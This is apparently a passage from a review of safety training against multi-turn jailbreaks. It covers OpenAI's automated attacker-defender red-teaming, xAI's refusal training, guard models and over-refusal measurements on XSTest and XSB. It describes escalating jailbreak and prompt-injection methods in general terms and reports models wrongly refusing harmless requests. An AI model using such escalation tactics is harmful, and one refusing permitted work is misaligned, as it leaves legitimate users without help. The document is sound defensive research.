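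Filters can also process whole conversations. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes training guard models on compressed versions of multi-turn conversations. These models can detect a harmful purpose that no single message reveals.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, surrounds them with classifiers, and checks for abuse afterward. The stronger safeguards around GPT-5.6 included classifiers that check the model's activations for cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model itself and made the safeguards better at using context from several conversations. To separate the effect of training from these other changes, testers need to run the same conversations with the filters off.

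### What developers disclose about their training data

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most detailed account of this training from a frontier developer. It describes training an attacker alongside many defenders, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. In some exercises, the attacker steers a conversation over several turns before making the harmful request. The defender is rewarded for refusing or answering safely. The team used many defenders because early runs with only one often produced a narrow range of attacks.

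However, Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, its main focus. The attacks they describe adding to GPT-5.6's training are prompt injections. The paper shows that OpenAI can generate adaptive multi-turn jailbreaks for training, but not that GPT-5.6 learned from them.

Their tests of GPT-5.6 are still a good example of how to check for generalisation. They trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left one dataset from each area, and all of agentic coding, out of training. The model resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks in these tests. A similar test for jailbreaks could leave entire conversational strategies out of training.

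In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits "new robustness safety training techniques" for making the model harder to jailbreak, "including across longer trajectories". These techniques could involve training on adversarial conversations, on long tasks with software tools, or neither.

xAI (2026) describes two steps in its model card for Grok 4.20. The company first trains the model on examples that reason about its refusal policy, and then applies reinforcement learning with harmless and harmful queries. The data are partly synthetic and partly from real use, and the model itself helps to generate attacks. This description doesn't specify whether the queries include earlier turns. The refusal test that follows it uses single requests.

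OpenAI's Production Benchmarks and Anthropic's separate multi-turn scores don't show how the companies train their models, since a company can test conversations without training on them. To judge the training, outsiders would need to know what share of the safety-training examples are conversations, how long they run, and whether the attacker responds to the model or follows a script. The accounts from OpenAI and xAI give none of these details.

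*TurnWise* (2026) finds that training recipes for open models, which are easier to inspect, contain too few multi-turn conversations, and that adding synthetic ones improves models' performance in conversation. The paper covers general ability rather than safety, but its findings make it more plausible that safety data also contains too few multi-turn conversations.

### Refusing harmless requests

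A model that has learned to treat gradual escalation as a warning sign can wrongly refuse a person who asks for a detail they need. Someone might spend an hour talking about a relative's overdose, an abusive partner or the plot of a crime novel, using many of the same words as an attacker and perhaps moving from general questions to specific ones. One wrong refusal may lead to more, since Simhi and colleagues found that models tend to repeat an earlier refusal.

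Researchers call this over-refusal and usually measure it with single prompts. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests, such as how to kill a stalled computer program, that resemble harmful ones. XSB is a newer test of the same kind. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Training | Model | XSTest, before | XSTest, after | XSB, before | XSB, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
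| MTSA, original study | Zephyr | 28.3 | 23.1 | – | – |
| MTSA, original study | Llama 2 | 34.0 | 25.2 | – | – |
| MTSA objective, later study | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 10.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| MTSA objective, later study | Qwen3 8B | 7.2 | 38.4 | 15.6 | 53.5 |
| ShallowDefend, no judge | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 20.4 | 30.0 | 54.4 |
| ShallowDefend, no judge | Qwen3 8B | 7.2 | 26.4 | 15.6 | 56.8 |

Guo and colleagues' results table shows that their models became both safer and less prone to over-refusal, but their text reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal, and they don't explain the contradiction. Ma and colleagues found that MTSA's objective barely changed XSTest refusals on Llama, where it also improved safety least. On Qwen, where it improved safety much more, it raised refusals fivefold.

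Qwen's refusals on XSB more than tripled with Ma and colleagues' method, though they call its side effects modest. General ability stayed within about a point of the original in their tests, but those tests bypass the chat format in which the model answers or refuses requests, so they were unlikely to detect a change in refusals. The harmless training conversations matched the harmful ones in form and length, but if few of them dealt with sensitive subjects, the model may have learned to refuse requests because of their subject rather than their harmful purpose.

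Single-prompt tests can't measure how often long conversations break down. Wrong refusals add up over many turns, as unsafe replies do, so a model with an independent 2% chance of refusing each harmless message will refuse at least once in about a third of 20-turn conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) presents a test closer to such conversations, with 30 harmless scenarios of 20 prompts each. People label every reply as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the refusal rate at turn *n* is the share of the 30 replies at that turn that refuse. Refusals could build up as a model's replies drift from the expected course of the conversation.

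That test has two limits. It has only 30 scenarios, so changing one label moves the rate at a given turn by more than three percentage points. The model also receives only its four most recent replies, so at turn 20 it no longer sees its replies from the first 15 turns. A harmless explanation the person gave at the start could be missing when it becomes relevant.

The timing of refusals also matters. In *Reflections and Fragments*, training made the Qwen model refuse harmful requests more often from the first turn, while on Gemma the increase came later. Early refusals stop attacks in few turns, but they also give a legitimate user less chance to explain. To measure the effect on legitimate users, researchers could pair each attack with a harmless conversation of the same length on the same subject, then count how many harmless conversations the model interrupts with a refusal, and at which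 turn.

OpenAI tries to refuse legitimate requests from fewer people. It has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The model is more permissive with other users, but a doctor or security researcher the company flags by mistake will get more refusals in every sensitive conversation.
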